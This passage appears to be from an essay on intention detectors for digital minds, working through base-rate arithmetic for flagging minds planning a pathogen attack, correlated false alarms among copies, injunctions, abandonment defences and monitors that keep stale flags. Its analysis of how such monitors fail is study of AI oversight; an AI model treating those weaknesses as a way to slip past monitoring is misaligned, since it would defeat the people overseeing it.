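Suppose a million digital minds are representing a pathogen and ten of them are planning an attack. A detector catches 95% of planners and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

planners flagged = 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

others flagged = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

The detector therefore flags about 10,010 minds, of which 9 or 10 are planners. Although the detector catches 95% of planners, a flagged mind has less than a one in a thousand chance of being one. Innocent minds outnumber planners by about 100,000 to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

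For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent mind in 105,000. For 95% to be correct, the rate would have to be about one in two million. Proving that a detector was this good would also be very hard. If it raises no false alarms in *n* independent tests, researchers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate of one in two million, they would need about six million correctly labelled innocent cases, with the same share of defenders and novelists as in real use.

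Testing the flagged minds again would help a lot if the detectors' errors were independent. A second detector with the same accuracy would leave 9 planners and about 100 innocent minds, and a third would leave 8 or 9 planners and about one innocent mind. But if 5,000 of the false alarms were defenders flagged because their plans were realistic, another detector of the same kind would probably flag nearly all of them again. Digital minds make this worse, because one misread defender running as 10,000 copies could account for all the false alarms.

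The flag would therefore be almost useless as proof of guilt, but it could still be a good reason to look further. It would narrow a million minds to about 10,010 and usually miss no more than one planner. If each inquiry took an hour, five investigators could finish in about a year.

The inquiry should look for a different kind of evidence, such as steps toward an attack. Suppose 200 of the million minds had also tried to get restricted materials without a licence, and five of those were planners. If the detector was equally accurate in this group, it would flag about five planners and two others, so roughly 70% of its flags would be correct. That would justify stopping an order while someone investigated, but not a conviction. Investigators could also offer a safer simulation that produced no attack plan and see who accepted it.

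Even an inquiry can do serious harm. Valle spent 20 months in custody before his sentencing, and the courts then threw out the conspiracy charge. Nearly all of the 10,000 innocent minds would be doing legitimate work, and if many were defenders, long delays could make an attack easier. A better model is the court order that PolicyRisk's *Injunctions* describes in American law on biological weapons. The government can have an activity stopped, and the person can fight the order by proving that the activity had a peaceful purpose and used a type and amount of material reasonable for that purpose. For a digital mind, a similar order could block one dangerous action and let the mind continue its other work.

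### When a planner changes their mind

An inquiry also gives a real planner time to reconsider. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff, whose view Mendlow discusses, thinks the law should leave room for this. In his view, until people begin to commit a crime, the state should treat them as able to respond to reasons, so it may argue with and warn them but not punish them. Mendlow replies that if someone is certain to go ahead, giving them the benefit of the doubt is naive, not respectful.

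Nobody has that certainty about people. Researchers could get closer to it with a digital mind by making 100 copies at the moment it formed the intention and letting them run in a simulation. If 90 went ahead, that would be a very good reason to block the original's next step, but the original might still have stopped, as the other ten copies did.

The legal effect of a change of mind depends on the crime. As Straub pointed out, a conspiracy remains a crime even if the conspirators abandon it, because they have already agreed on it, intended it and taken a step towards it. If forming an intention were a crime, a planner who gave up the idea after a minute would already be guilty, and so would have less reason to give it up. Mendlow notes that the law could avoid this with a defence for people who abandon their intentions before the authorities intervene.

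To apply that defence, a court would need to know when the intention ended as well as when it began. Detecting an intention at nine o'clock wouldn't show that the person still had it at ten. A monitor that stored every intention it detected, without checking whether the person had since dropped it, would keep flagging people who had already decided not to go ahead.
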